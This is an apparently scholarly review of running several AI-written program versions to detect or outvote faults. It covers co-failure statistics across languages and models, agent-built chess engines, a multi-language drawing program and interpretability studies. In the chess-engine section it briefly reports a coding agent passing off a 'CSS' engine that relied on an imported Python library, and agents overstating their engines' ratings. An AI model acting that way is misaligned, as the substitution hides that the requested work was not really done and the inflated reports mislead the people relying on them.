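| 0 | −2.00 |
| 1 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3.00 |

Two versions with identical failure vectors always score √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten tests. The average over all pairs was 2.04, about two thirds of that maximum. On the average problem, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. This is a high proportion for so few tests, because even a pair with the maximum score may match by chance. If two versions each fail only one of the ten tests, chance would make it the same test, for a score of 3, one time in ten.

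The calculation treats every test as equally hard, so even versions written in complete isolation, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, would get a positive score. The score therefore shows that failures coincide, but not why.

Dividing a score on ten tests by 3 gives φ, the correlation between the two failure vectors. This is the coefficient used for the launch interceptor programs.

| Pair of versions | Average score | Approximate φ |
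|---|---|---|
| Python with Python | 2.34 | 0.78 |
| C with C++ | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| C++ with Rust | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Python with Java | 1.88 | 0.63 |

Someone with a Python version would do better to add a Java version than another Python one, but the Python and Java versions would still share most of their failures. The difference between models is larger. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.80 with each other, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. On average, programs by different models scored 0.36 lower than programs by the same model, compared with a difference of 0.03 for different prompts.

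The researchers think Python programs fail in similar ways because they rely on the same high-level libraries, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong. Running time may also contribute, because timeouts tend to occur on the largest inputs, which are the same for every version. In the PROBE results, Python programs timed out on an average of 12% of test runs, compared with 6% to 8% in the other four languages.

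On edge cases, the average score rose to 3.39. The researchers take this as a sign that failures become more alike under difficult conditions, but much of the increase comes from the larger number of tests. With about 20 tests instead of ten, identical failure vectors score roughly 4.4 instead of 3, so the average would have risen to about 3.0 even if the correlation had not changed. The correlation seems to have risen too, from about 0.68 to 0.77.

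### How much of the possible gain voting delivered

Redundancy effectiveness is the gain from voting divided by the gain expected if versions failed independently. If three versions each pass 80 of 100 tests, independent failures would let a majority vote pass 89.6 on average, a gain of 9.6. If the vote passes 85, the gain is 5 and the effectiveness is 5/9.6, or 52%. It is zero if all three versions fail the same tests. It can also be negative. With ten tests, if one version fails tests 1 and 2, another fails 2 and 3, and the last fails 1 and 3, each version passes eight tests but the vote passes only seven.

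The researchers calculated the effectiveness of groups of three and five versions. They called a group mixed if it contained at least two languages, models or prompts.

| What varies | Three versions, all the same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, all the same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

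For groups of three, the researchers also compared the two kinds of group problem by problem, using a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether the differences are consistently in one direction. The probability of a difference at least this consistent arising by chance was below 0.001 for models, 0.007 for languages and 0.043 for prompts. The language effect is therefore probably not due to chance, but it is less than half the size of the model effect. The choice of languages hardly mattered in groups that combined two, as every pair had an effectiveness between 0.41 and 0.45. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models with the lowest co-failure score, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five.

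Single versions passed 88% of the tests on average, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. Voting among three versions therefore removed about a sixth of the failures, not the 44% that an effectiveness of 0.44 might suggest. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, voting removed two thirds, though mainly because it outvoted one very bad version. Three independent versions that each pass 88% of tests would pass 96% by voting, so the increase from 88% to 90% is only a quarter of the possible gain. The averages therefore suggest a lower effectiveness than the published overall figure of 0.43, which is presumably an average over many separate groups and can differ from a ratio of averages.

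Mixing languages or models did not visibly raise the share of tests passed. Groups of three passed 90% whether they used one language or several, and groups of five passed 92% in one language and 91% in several. Single-model groups did better than mixed-model groups, passing 94% against 91% for groups of five. The researchers attribute this difference to the filter. If 60 of a strong model's 75 programs for a problem survive it, they form 34,220 groups of three, while 30 survivors from a weak model form only 4,060. Strong models therefore dominate the single-model average, so the researchers prefer to compare effectiveness.

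But no combination was right more often than the best single model. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, passed 97% of the tests by voting, while GPT-OSS alone passed 98%. The researchers recommend testing the strongest available model on its own before building a system with several versions. This advice applies to voting, where two weaker versions can overrule a better one, whereas a 1-out-of-2 pair can never fail more often than its better member.

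### Why so many faults crossed languages

The researchers read about 650 partly correct programs for 15 problems to find out what caused the shared failures. They chose problems with very high, very low and intermediate co-failure scores.

One frequent fault was a slow algorithm. In one problem, many programs took a number of steps proportional to an input K when a fixed number would have been enough. A simple example is a program that removes K items from a pile one at a time instead of subtracting K. It gives the right answer for small inputs but runs out of time on large ones. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with the timeout fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

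A faster language helps little here. If K is a trillion, even a program that takes a billion steps a second needs more than a quarter of an hour. PROBE also removed much of the advantage a fast language might have had on moderate inputs by setting a separate time limit for each language. The limit is three times the running time of the slowest human reference solution on its longest test, so a Python program is timed against other Python programs.

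Another group of programs crashed because they created large arrays as local variables. In C and C++, such arrays go on the stack, a region of memory that is often limited to about 8 megabytes. A table of 2,000 by 2,000 ordinary integers takes 16 megabytes, so the program crashes even if its method is correct. Of all the faults, this is the one a different runtime could most clearly have removed, because Java and Python keep the contents of arrays and lists in a separate, much larger region. Raising the stack limit would also have worked, without a new version of the program.

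The other main fault was a shortcut that ignored the structure of the input. One problem is to determine whether values on a grid are connected, which depends on where they lie. Several programs used only overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, so they couldn't distinguish grids of the same size with different layouts. Changing the runtime can't fix this mistake. The 34 partly correct programs for that problem had 16 different failure vectors, but most of the programs shared this mistake. Two models wrote 17 of the 34. As with the students who forgot that three points in a line can form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, programs can share a mistake without failing on exactly the same inputs.

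The researchers also mention integer overflow, which a Python version would normally avoid. A larger collection of crashes shows how much such failures depend on the runtime. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) used a language model to classify the errors in programs that seven models wrote for all 1,651 PROBE problems, and checked a sample by hand. The table gives the number of programs with each kind of runtime error under the baseline prompt.

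| Runtime error | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index outside an array | 1,510 | 970 | 1,845 | 1,603 |
| Failure to obtain memory | 946 | 173 | 62 | 30 |
| Recursion too deep | 35 | 130 | 580 | 166 |
| Numeric overflow | 145 | 62 | 220 | 2,508 |
| Input not in the expected form | 36 | 69 | 1,045 | 1,264 |

(Rust's figures would probably be higher if more of its programs had run at all. Nearly twice as many failed to compile in Rust as in C.)

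Memory failures are the clearest reason to use a second language, since they made up 32% of runtime errors in C but only 1.5% in Java. Java's default stack is comparatively small, however, and deep recursion exhausts it. A C version and a Java version can therefore make up for each other's failures, provided that the system needs only one good version.

Rust's overflow count is large because its debug checks turn a silent wrong number into a crash. Java and Rust are also stricter about input, while the usual input functions in C and C++ skip blank lines, which can hide a mismatch or silently pass on a wrong value. In these cases the fault is often present in every language, but it is easier to see in some than in others. A voter can handle a visible crash more easily, but both studies count it like any other failure, so it doesn't raise their results.

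Indexing errors are common in all four languages. Crashes are also a minority of failures. In the PROBE results for C, on average about 4% of test runs ended in a runtime error, 6% timed out, and about 35% produced a wrong answer. Some of the wrong answers may come from silent overflow, but these proportions may explain why changing the language removed so few shared failures.

### Why the two July studies disagree about language

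Campos presented both projects together to a working group on dependable computing before either paper appeared (*Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*, 2026). His slides, which end under the heading "(not yet) Conclusions", list prescribing a language as helpful in the contest archive study. For the 224 problems, he emphasises using different models and notes that failures remain strongly correlated.

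Part of the disagreement comes from how the systems combine their versions. Almeida and colleagues studied 1-out-of-2 pairs, in which one version without the fault is enough to prevent a failure. A majority vote among three needs two such versions. Suppose 30% of C and Java programs have an overflow fault that affects 10% of inputs, Python programs never have it, and there are no other faults.

| System | One language (Java) | Mixed languages |
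|---|---|---|
| Pair | R = 3.3 | No joint failures, so R is infinite (Java and Python) |
| Vote among three | Effectiveness 31% | Effectiveness 58% (Java, C and Python) |

The difference between languages that makes the pair perfect still leaves the vote well short of independence, because the Java and C versions can outvote the Python one. The study further weakens the effect by counting a group as mixed even if two of its three programs are in the same language, such as two in Java and one in Python. If all 900 programs for a problem are available, about half the mixed groups are of this kind. Groups with three different languages might have done somewhat better than 0.44.

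The two measures also treat the same improvement very differently. The ratio R has no upper limit and keeps growing as joint failures become rarer, while effectiveness is close to 1 once most failures have gone. The archive study's most striking result was a ninefold rise in R with C++ and Java, from 4,790 to 44,378. Effectiveness, the other study's measure, would increase only from 99.98% to 100.00%. Which measure matters depends on how rarely the system may fail.

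The programs also differed. Almeida and colleagues obtained their highest ratios after removing nearly all faulty programs from the pools. The study of 224 problems kept every program that passed three basic tests, and about a third of these had a fault. It ran roughly 30 tests per problem, too few to distinguish a version that fails once in a thousand inputs from a perfect one, whereas the archive study ran 5,000 tests on two of its problems. The study of 224 problems therefore mostly measures common faults, such as slow algorithms, while the archive study can detect rare ones. Language could matter more for rare faults, as it did among human programmers, whose loop mistakes became prominent only after the most common misreading was gone.

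But the evidence for a large effect on rare faults comes from a single problem, 3n + 1. An average over 224 problems can hide a few where language matters greatly, but it is a better guide to a new problem than the result from one problem. For common faults, the best estimate is that changing the language brings a modest gain and changing the model a larger one.

#### One model in one language or in several

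Neither of the main comparisons is between one model writing in several languages and the same model writing repeatedly in one language. Many users need that comparison because they have access to one good model and want to know whether to request three Python programs or one each in Python, Java and Rust.

The archive study combined 14 models in each of its language pools. In the study of 224 problems, nearly all the "one language" and "one model" groups also vary in the other factor. Each model wrote 15 programs per language for each problem, 75 in all. If all of them pass the filter, 97% of the possible groups of three from one model contain at least two languages, and half contain three. More than 99% of the groups of three in one language contain at least two models.

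The figure of 0.27 for single-model groups comes almost entirely from groups that used more than one language, and these still did much worse than groups from different models. Using several languages evidently doesn't make up for using a single model. How much worse the single-model groups would have done in one language is unknown, because the few that used only one are averaged with the rest. The figures of 0.37 and 0.44 for language don't answer this either, since they show what a second language adds when the models already differ. The experiment produced the programs needed for the comparison, but the published table doesn't separate them.

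The question matters more for strong models. Their failures differed most from those of other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model remained strongly correlated. On edge cases, pairs of GPT-OSS programs scored 1.47 higher than pairs of one GPT-OSS program and one program by another model, compared with an average difference of 0.78.

The twelve models are small or older than the leading models of late 2026. They include Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several Qwen2.5 models, and the newer ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are also no longer current. Newer models may avoid the slow algorithms that caused many of the shared timeouts, as the strongest of the twelve did. That would change the mix of faults and therefore the value of a second language, but it is unclear from these data whether that value would rise or fall.

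The researchers argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because they are short, self-contained and unambiguous, so versions that fail together on them are unlikely to be more independent in real software. This is less certain in light of PODS, where five of the seven faults found by comparing the final reactor programs occurred in only one version, although most came from unclear requirements given to all the teams. Larger programs also depend more on libraries, memory and input handling, where languages differ more than they do in a contest solution.

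## Whole applications written by agents in many languages

Contest solutions involve few design decisions, so they reveal little about whether a model plans a program differently when the language changes. A chess engine or a drawing program has dozens of parts, and its author has to decide which to include and how to fit them together. In June 2026 two papers described programs of this size that coding agents had written in several languages. The papers show which design decisions changed with the language and what made versions disagree, but neither measured how often the versions failed on the same inputs.

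### Thirty-four chess engines

Acher and Jézéquel (2026) describe the larger collection in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* Between February and April 2026, Acher had Claude Code and Codex write chess engines, programs that choose moves, in 17 languages. These include Python, Java, C, Rust, COBOL, SQL, the typesetting language TeX, the proof languages Lean and Rocq, and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The agents built 29 of the 34 engines from scratch under one protocol. The other five were special cases, including two translations of a Java engine.

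Acher asked the agents for a chess engine in a given language and a measurement of its playing strength, then installed missing tools, passed on error messages and gave general prompts such as "improve the Elo" (its rating). An audit of 374 follow-up prompts found none that named an algorithm or a data structure, so the agents made the design decisions themselves.

The agents began with a common core: the rules of chess, a search that assumes good play by both sides, and an evaluation that adds up the value of the pieces. Acher and Jézéquel searched each engine for 38 standard features and checked the unusual languages by hand. Among the engines whose development they traced, a Ruby engine and a COBOL engine ended up with similar features, although one agent added them in a single burst and the other over 37 steps. The TeX and Brainfuck engines had a different set because the advanced features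 would have made slow programs even slower.

The language had more influence on how the agents coded a feature. Most engines keep a table of positions they have already analysed. This was a flat array in C, C++ and Java, Ruby's built-in hash in one Ruby engine, and a table with 500,000 entries in a COBOL engine. Faults in such parts would probably differ too, since a C program can write past the end of an array, while a Ruby hash grows as entries are added.

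But engines in the same language also differed. In C, Claude Code stored the board as patterns of bits, while Codex used an eight-by-eight array. The two COBOL engines built from scratch also had different board layouts. Acher and Jézéquel ran only one to three sessions per language, so they don't claim to separate the effect of the language from this variation.

### One search routine in three languages

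The closest comparison concerns quiescence search. An engine looks a certain number of moves ahead and then judges the position, which goes badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If a queen has just taken a defended pawn, the engine seems to be a pawn up, but on the next move it loses the queen. Quiescence search therefore continues with captures until the position is quiet. It has five steps:

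1. Judge the position as it stands (chess programmers call this "stand pat", a term from poker).
2. Stop if the score is already so good that the opponent would have avoided this line.
3. If the score beats the best one found so far, remember it.
4. List the possible captures.
5. Try each capture by running the same routine for the opponent, with the sign of the score reversed.

All 26 routines that Acher and Jézéquel could compare follow these steps. Their paper prints three in full, from engines written in Java, Rocq and COBOL. The Java routine uses an ordinary loop. Rocq accepts only functions that provably end, so the Rocq routine uses two counters that run down to zero. The COBOL routine steps through a numbered list and keeps its intermediate results in named fields.

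To measure similarity, Acher and Jézéquel calculated the share of words that two routines have in common, and did the same for a list of 13 algorithmic steps and options. The scores for steps are too low here because the automatic search missed steps 2, 3 and 5 in the Rocq and COBOL routines, although the printed code contains them. The last column shows the scores with these steps included.

| Pair | Words in common | Steps in common, published | Steps in common, corrected |
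|---|---|---|---|
| Java and Rocq | 10% | 38% | 75% |
| Java and COBOL | 9% | 22% | 56% |
| Rocq and COBOL | 8% | 60% | 75% |

So programs that look almost entirely different can have nearly the same design. Elsewhere in the collection, a Java engine and a C engine shared 88% of their steps. Acher and Jézéquel conclude that the agents have absorbed an abstract specification of chess programming, much of it from the Chess Programming Wiki, and can write it out in any language. They cite the term "stand pat" as evidence of the wiki's influence, since it appears in 19 of the 26 routines, across 11 languages. They also cite an optional shortcut that skips captures unless winning a queen could change the result. Every engine with this shortcut valued the queen at 9 to 9.5 pawns, as the wiki does. The queen values are weaker evidence than Acher and Jézéquel suggest, because chess books have long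 valued a queen at nine pawns.

The similarity may also be greater for chess than for other tasks. Human programmers follow the same standard design for chess programs, and a model could plan more differently in each language if the task had no published design.

The routines also have gaps in common. When the king is in check, the Java engine considers every legal reply, but the Rocq and COBOL engines still look only at captures. They can therefore mistake a checkmate at the end of an exchange for an ordinary position. Most of the other engines don't consider every reply either. Those that do are mainly the ones Acher had kept asking the agent to strengthen, so the amount of prompting may have mattered more than the language. Engines with this gap still play legal chess, but a shared fault would arise in the same way, with agents reproducing the well-known core in every language and leaving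 out the same refinements.

The agents estimated their engines' ratings by playing test games. For 19 of the 23 engines that also had an independent rating, the estimate was too high, by between 87 and 1,078 points. Acher and Jézéquel blame too few games and too little time per move. Agents overestimated ratings in Java, COBOL, SQL and assembly language alike, and used the inflated estimates to decide which changes to keep.

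Coincident failures could have been measured for the rules of chess, because the number of legal move sequences of a given length from a given position has one right answer. From the starting position, there are 20 sequences of one move and 400 of two, and the Chess Programming Wiki publishes many such counts. But the agents usually ran this check within their first two prompts and fixed the faults it exposed, so testing the finished engines would reveal little about the faults in the first drafts. The engines' choice of moves could not be used for such a test, because two good engines can prefer different moves.

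### Strength, cost and borrowed chess rules

Acher and Jézéquel rated the engines by playing them against opponents of known strength and, where necessary, against each other. A player rated 200 points higher than its opponent should score about three points out of four. Acher and Jézéquel calculated costs at one fixed price for all models. The table covers the 29 engines built from scratch, but it lacks a cost or rating for a few of them.

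| Language family | Engines | Rating | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream (Python, Java, C, C++, Rust, Ruby) | 13 | 1,346–2,096 | $2–$114 |
| Specialised (APL, Icon, Lean, Why3, Rocq) | 6 | 686–1,618 | $1–$175 |
| Legacy (COBOL, assembly) | 3 | 1,274–1,403 | $66–$474 |
| Markup and databases (TeX, CSS, SQL) | 5 | 523 (SQL only) | $8–$170 |
| Brainfuck | 2 | 1,299 (one engine) | $58–$235 |

Java and Rust engines took the top places, but language only loosely limited an engine's strength. The two Java engines were 587 points apart. The better Ruby engine beat both C engines by more than 300 points, although the fastest C engine examined about 200 times as many positions per second as Ruby. The strongest engine took three prompts and cost about $2.

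A version in a redundant system can be too slow to use. One TeX engine and one Brainfuck engine needed more than 30 seconds per move and lost their games by running out of time. In a system with a deadline, a correct answer that comes too late is a failure, and a slow language can cause that failure on every input.

Some engines were also less different than their languages suggest. When Codex was asked for an engine in CSS, the language for styling web pages, it imported the Python library python-chess for the rules and used CSS only to draw the board. For its Rust engine, it took board handling and move generation from an existing Rust library and wrote only the search and evaluation. Codex also left part of its Brainfuck engine's logic in Python. Claude Code argued against this when Acher suggested it, and kept all the chess decisions in Brainfuck. The other 27 engines built from scratch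 showed no sign of copied code or an imported chess library.

If someone had paired that CSS draft with a Python engine that used the same library, a mistake in the library's castling rule would have appeared in both. The Rocq and Why3 engines are both converted to OCaml before they run. Anyone who orders versions in different languages should therefore check the import lists and build files before counting the versions as different.

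### A drawing program in five versions

In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) used several versions of a program to find faults before release instead of outvoting them in operation. Working alone with Claude Code for an estimated 120 to 160 evening hours, Hickey built a drawing program in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, plus a simpler browser version. The drawing program has 27 drawing tools, 14 panels and 22 dialogs.

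All five versions share a specification of about 23,000 lines of YAML. Each version contains an interpreter that reads the specification at start-up and builds the buttons, sliders and menus. Programmers (here mostly the agent) write separate code only for what YAML can't express. The specification for the panel for setting colours has 890 lines. The OCaml version needed no code of its own for this panel, while the Swift version needed 59 lines, the Python version 123 and the Rust version about 1,300.

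Hickey went through numbered test scenarios by hand in each version, including 98 for the colour panel, and looked for differences. This applied back-to-back testing, which the PODS reactor project also used, to a user interface. The versions disagreed, for example, on what happens when a user drags the saturation slider to zero and back. Saturation is how vivid a colour is, and hue is its position on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees and green at 120.

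| Step | Hue, saturation, brightness | Colour on screen (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 120°, 80%, 60% | Green (31, 153, 31) |
| Saturation to zero | Any hue, 0%, 60% | Grey (153, 153, 153) |
| Back to 80%, hue kept | 120°, 80%, 60% | Green (31, 153, 31) |
| Back to 80%, hue reset | 0°, 80%, 60% | Red (153, 31, 31) |

Grey has no hue, so a program that calculates the hue from a grey on screen typically falls back on zero, which is red. The Python and Rust versions did this, and the user's green came back as red. The OCaml and Swift versions stored the old hue. The specification didn't require either behaviour, so Hickey added a rule that the program must keep the old hue.

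The same gap appeared in the colour model for printing, which mixes cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink. At 100% black, the other three inks make no difference on screen. Only one of the four main versions kept their values at that point. The other three set them to zero, so moving the black slider back gave a shade of grey instead of the original colour.

A majority vote would have worked badly here. The four versions split evenly over the hue, and the majority was wrong about the inks. Of the five disagreements that Hickey describes for this panel, only one was a fault in a single version, the Python program, which discarded a colour code the user had typed. Each of the other four involved faulty behaviour in at least two versions, written in different languages. Five examples from one panel are too few to estimate a rate, but they explain why versions unsuited to majority voting can still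 be useful for testing, which requires only a disagreement and someone who can decide what the program should have done.

#### Why the second version finds the most

Hickey found that when a specification allows two readings, the model picks one and doesn't mention the other. With a single version, that choice looks like the intended behaviour. A second version that makes the other choice exposes the gap in the specification. Hickey reports that most gaps were found this way, a third version exposed a few subtler ones, and further versions mainly confirmed that earlier corrections had reached every version.

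Hickey doesn't give counts, but a simple calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose a gap allows two readings, and each version independently picks the less common one with probability p. The chance that n versions don't all pick the same reading is then 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of the less common reading | 2 versions | 3 versions | 4 versions | 5 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
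| 10% | 18% | 27% | 34% | 41% |

The third version adds exactly half as much as the second, whatever the value of p. Later versions still help with rare readings, so in the bottom row, stopping at two versions would miss more than half of the gaps that five would find.

Hickey's versions were less independent than this calculation assumes. A mistake in the shared YAML affects all five. The interpreter began as a Python program, which the project then reused or ported to the other languages, so a mistake in its logic could end up in the other versions too. New features usually went from the browser version to Rust, Swift, OCaml and finally Python, and the later versions benefited from problems found in the earlier ones. One person decided which behaviour was right in every case, and the same Claude models wrote the code.

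Hickey acknowledges that the shared specification and training data weaken independence, but argues that five languages and interface frameworks provide diversity that 1980s projects typically lacked. The frameworks are a real difference, but the UCLA landing programs were already written in six languages.

Testing also leaves fewer faults for voting to mask later, as the fault counts at KFK and UCLA suggested. Hickey's method is also laborious. Checking each version by hand took up more of the remaining time than writing the specification or the code, and Hickey thinks three or four versions would have brought most of the benefit.

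### Whether the plan comes before the syntax

These similarities may arise because a model represents programming concepts in a form common to all languages. It would then form a plan for the program before generating code in Java or COBOL. An error in that plan, like the wrong circle in the launch interceptor programs, would produce the same fault in every language.

Researchers can look for such a common form inside a model. A language model passes text through a few dozen layers of simple units called neurons, and the last layer determines the next piece of output. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations in the middle layers, whether they are English, Chinese, code or images. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier paper's test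 on code as narrow, with a few cases such as the English "and" and the comma that does the same job in Python.

Kargaran and colleagues examined CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) as they translated short pieces of code between seven languages. They decoded each middle layer as if it were the last, to see which words the model was closest to. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, words such as "range" and "until" appeared in these layers at the point where Rust has only two dots. Neither word is a keyword in Java or Rust, but both occur in English or in other programming languages. Across all the translations, English words and keywords from several programming languages became prominent about halfway through the layers, before the correct output overtook them.

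They also tested whether a piece of code lay closer to its counterpart in another language than to any other piece. Just before the last layer, this was true about 90% of the time on average. However, the programs came from a teaching website that keeps the same structure and variable names in every language, so some of the closeness may come from the names. The task is a more serious limitation for the question of planning, because the original code already contains the plan and the model translating it doesn't have to choose an algorithm.

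Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found similar results with Llama 3.1 and a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Solutions to the same problem in different languages were most alike in the middle layers, where the researchers also had the most trouble recovering the code's grammar. They concluded that these layers hold a program's logic and that later layers turn it back into a particular language.

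Their other experiment found parts of Llama 3.1 that are specific to one programming language. They switched off small groups of the model's neurons and measured how many problems it could still solve in three attempts.

| Neurons switched off | Go | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 46% |
| 315 specific to Go | 4% | 45% |
| 315 at random | 33% | 48% |
| 4,656 specific to Python | 27% | 8% |
| 4,656 at random | 31% | 38% |
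| 12,087 common to all languages | 0% | 0% |
| 12,087 at random | 8% | 21% |

The Go result is striking because removing so few neurons made performance collapse in Go and barely changed it in the other language. The figures for the common neurons are less impressive than they look, since removing the same number at random also did great damage. The collapse in Go also doesn't show whether the model plans differently in that language, because it may still have had the right plan and only needed the missing neurons to write correct Go.

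*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared individual constructs in Python and Rust, using two models of about 7 billion parameters. For seven pairs of constructs, such as Python loops and Rust loops, it calculated how far the neurons that responded to one also responded to the other. The overlap depended on the model, averaging 39% in DeepSeek-Coder and 20% in Qwen2.5-Coder. In Qwen, function definitions overlapped by only 4%. The share of neurons specific to Rust constructs was two to three times the share specific to Python constructs. These results concern only syntax, and two programs can use the same kinds of loop for different algorithms.

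Evidence about the algorithms themselves is thinner and mixed. *Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (2025) mentions that one tool's Python programs and another tool's C programs seemed to use the same rule of thumb on three problems. But *code_transformed* (2025) found that models' reasoning about contest problems mentioned standard algorithms more often when the solution was to be in C or C++ than in Python. So models might well choose different algorithms in C or C++ than in Python, although a model can mention an algorithm without using it.

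*The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) found in 46,535 experiments that incidental words outside the task description can steer a model towards one algorithm or another, even when all the resulting programs pass the same tests. The name of a programming language could plausibly also influence the choice of algorithm.

*How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025) studied the variety of algorithms in models' code. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) later compared 24 models with human programmers. Without special prompting, the models' solutions had only about 31% of the algorithmic diversity of the human ones, and the best method for increasing it reached about 70%. Models could also follow a human strategy when prompted with one. Naming the algorithms is therefore a more direct way to get two versions with different algorithms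 than naming two languages and hoping the algorithms will differ.

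## One model answering in several languages, and versions made by translation

The July studies did not settle whether one model's programs in several languages fail together less often than its programs in a single language. A 2024 experiment comes closer to an answer, although the researchers were trying to solve reasoning problems, not build redundant systems. Another easy way to get versions in several languages is to have the model write one program and then translate it. The two methods guard against different faults because a good translation keeps the original algorithm, which a newly written program may not.

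### A vote among five languages

In the "program of thoughts" technique, a language model answers a question by writing a short program, and running the program gives the answer. Researchers had used only Python for this. In *Python is Not Always the Best Choice*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added R, C++, Java and JavaScript. Their method, MultiPoT, has four steps:

1. The researchers write a prompt for each language. All the prompts contain the same example questions, solved with the same algorithm but in each language's usual style.
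2. The model writes one program per language for a new question.
3. The programs run, and each produces an answer.
4. The most common answer wins. In a tie, the method takes the answer to which the model assigned the higher total probability.

One question asks for the date a year before the last day of the first quarter of 2008. Python's "timedelta", which represents differences between dates, has no unit for years, so the Python program subtracted 365 days. Because 2008 was a leap year, this gives 1 April 2007 instead of 31 March. The R and JavaScript programs changed the year directly and got the right date. The mistake came from a limitation of Python's library, so programs in other languages could avoid it.

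Luo and colleagues compared this vote with a vote among five programs that the same model wrote in a single language. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across five kinds of task: word problems, harder mathematics, dates, tables and the positions of objects.

| Model | Five in Python | Five in the model's best language | One in each of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72.8 | 73.9 (JavaScript) | 77.4 |
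| StarCoder | 50.2 | 51.5 (JavaScript) | 53.9 |
| Code Llama | 63.5 | 66.1 (Java) | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 67.4 | 69.1 (Java) | 70.3 |

With the same number of programs, mixing languages scored 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points higher than using only Python, but only 0.1 to 3.5 points higher than using the best single language. The second comparison is strict, since a user wouldn't know in advance which language is best. On some tasks, though, the choice of language explains the whole gain over Python. For example, ChatGPT answered 48% of the date questions correctly with five Python programs, and 59% with either five R programs or the mixture.

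Differences in language style also seemed to matter. Luo and colleagues replaced JavaScript with Java in a vote among Python, R and JavaScript programs. The vote improved by about one point, even though Java on its own did worse than JavaScript with both models they tested, ChatGPT and StarCoder. They attribute the improvement to Java's static typing. Java, unlike the other three languages, requires the programmer to declare what kind of value each variable holds. Similarly, in the results for human contest programs, pairs of similar languages gained least.

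Two features of the experiment make the effect of language hard to isolate. Each language had its own prompt, so the mixture also varied the prompts. Luo and colleagues also sampled the single-language programs at a fairly low temperature of 0.4, which probably made them more alike than they would have been at a higher temperature. The shared algorithm in the examples has the opposite effect on the comparison, because it makes the model less likely to plan differently in each language.

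### Retrying in another language

Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Programming Language Ensemble for Code Generation in Large Language Model*, used several languages but did not vote among the resulting programs. The model first writes a Python program, which is run on a few visible tests. If it fails, the model solves the task again in Java and translates the result into Python for another round of tests. If that fails too, the model does the same with C++. The first program to pass the visible tests is then run on the hidden tests. If none passes, the last attempt is used. The method produces a single Python program, so there are no other versions to outvote it when it is wrong.

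On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, the method raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 65.8% to 74.2% and that of the largest Llama 3.1 model from 86.5% to 93.4%. But the baseline allowed one attempt, while the method allowed three and used test results to choose among them. The method solved about a quarter of the tasks that GPT-3.5 had failed in the baseline. Two more attempts in Python might have done the same, but Xue and colleagues don't report that comparison. On HumanEval-plus, which has many more tests per task, GPT-3.5 gained less than one point, so many of the extra successes may have had faults that the original tests missed. The largest Llama model still gained 5.6 points.

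*Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) provides a better control, because it compares repair through translation with repeated repair in the original language. Its system, LANTERN, translates a faulty program into another language, repairs it there and translates it back. Translation raised the chance of at least one correct repair in ten attempts by 16.6 percentage points for Rust, 7.3 for PHP and 7.0 for Go. So changing the language can help a model find a correct program, especially if the model is weak in the original language.

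Later work has also aimed at more correct programs. *CodeChemist* (2025) has a model write ten programs in a language it knows well, and uses their majority output as the expected result when testing code in a rarer language. A mistake shared by most of the ten would become part of the tests. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that chooses three intermediate languages for each target language according to how well models write and translate them. This favours languages with few failures, whether or not those failures differ between languages.

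More recently, *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 99 LeetCode problems in seven languages. Twelve of the models passed more than 90% of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7%, so current models have little room to improve their accuracy on such tasks. These success rates alone don't show whether a model fails on the same problems in every language.

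### Why higher accuracy does not show independence

Suppose all of a model's Python versions fail on the same 100 of 1,000 inputs, and all its Java versions fail on the same 60 of those 100. A vote among three Python versions is right on 90% of inputs, and a vote among one Python and two Java versions is right on 94%. The improvement comes entirely from using a better language, because a single Java version is also right on 94%, and the Python version fails on every input where the Java versions fail.

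Benchmarks also usually record only whether a program solved a task, but redundancy depends on whether versions fail on the same inputs. A program that fails one hidden test scores the same as one that fails them all, so two versions could both count as failures without ever failing on the same input. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, each program answers only one question, so it has no other inputs to fail on.

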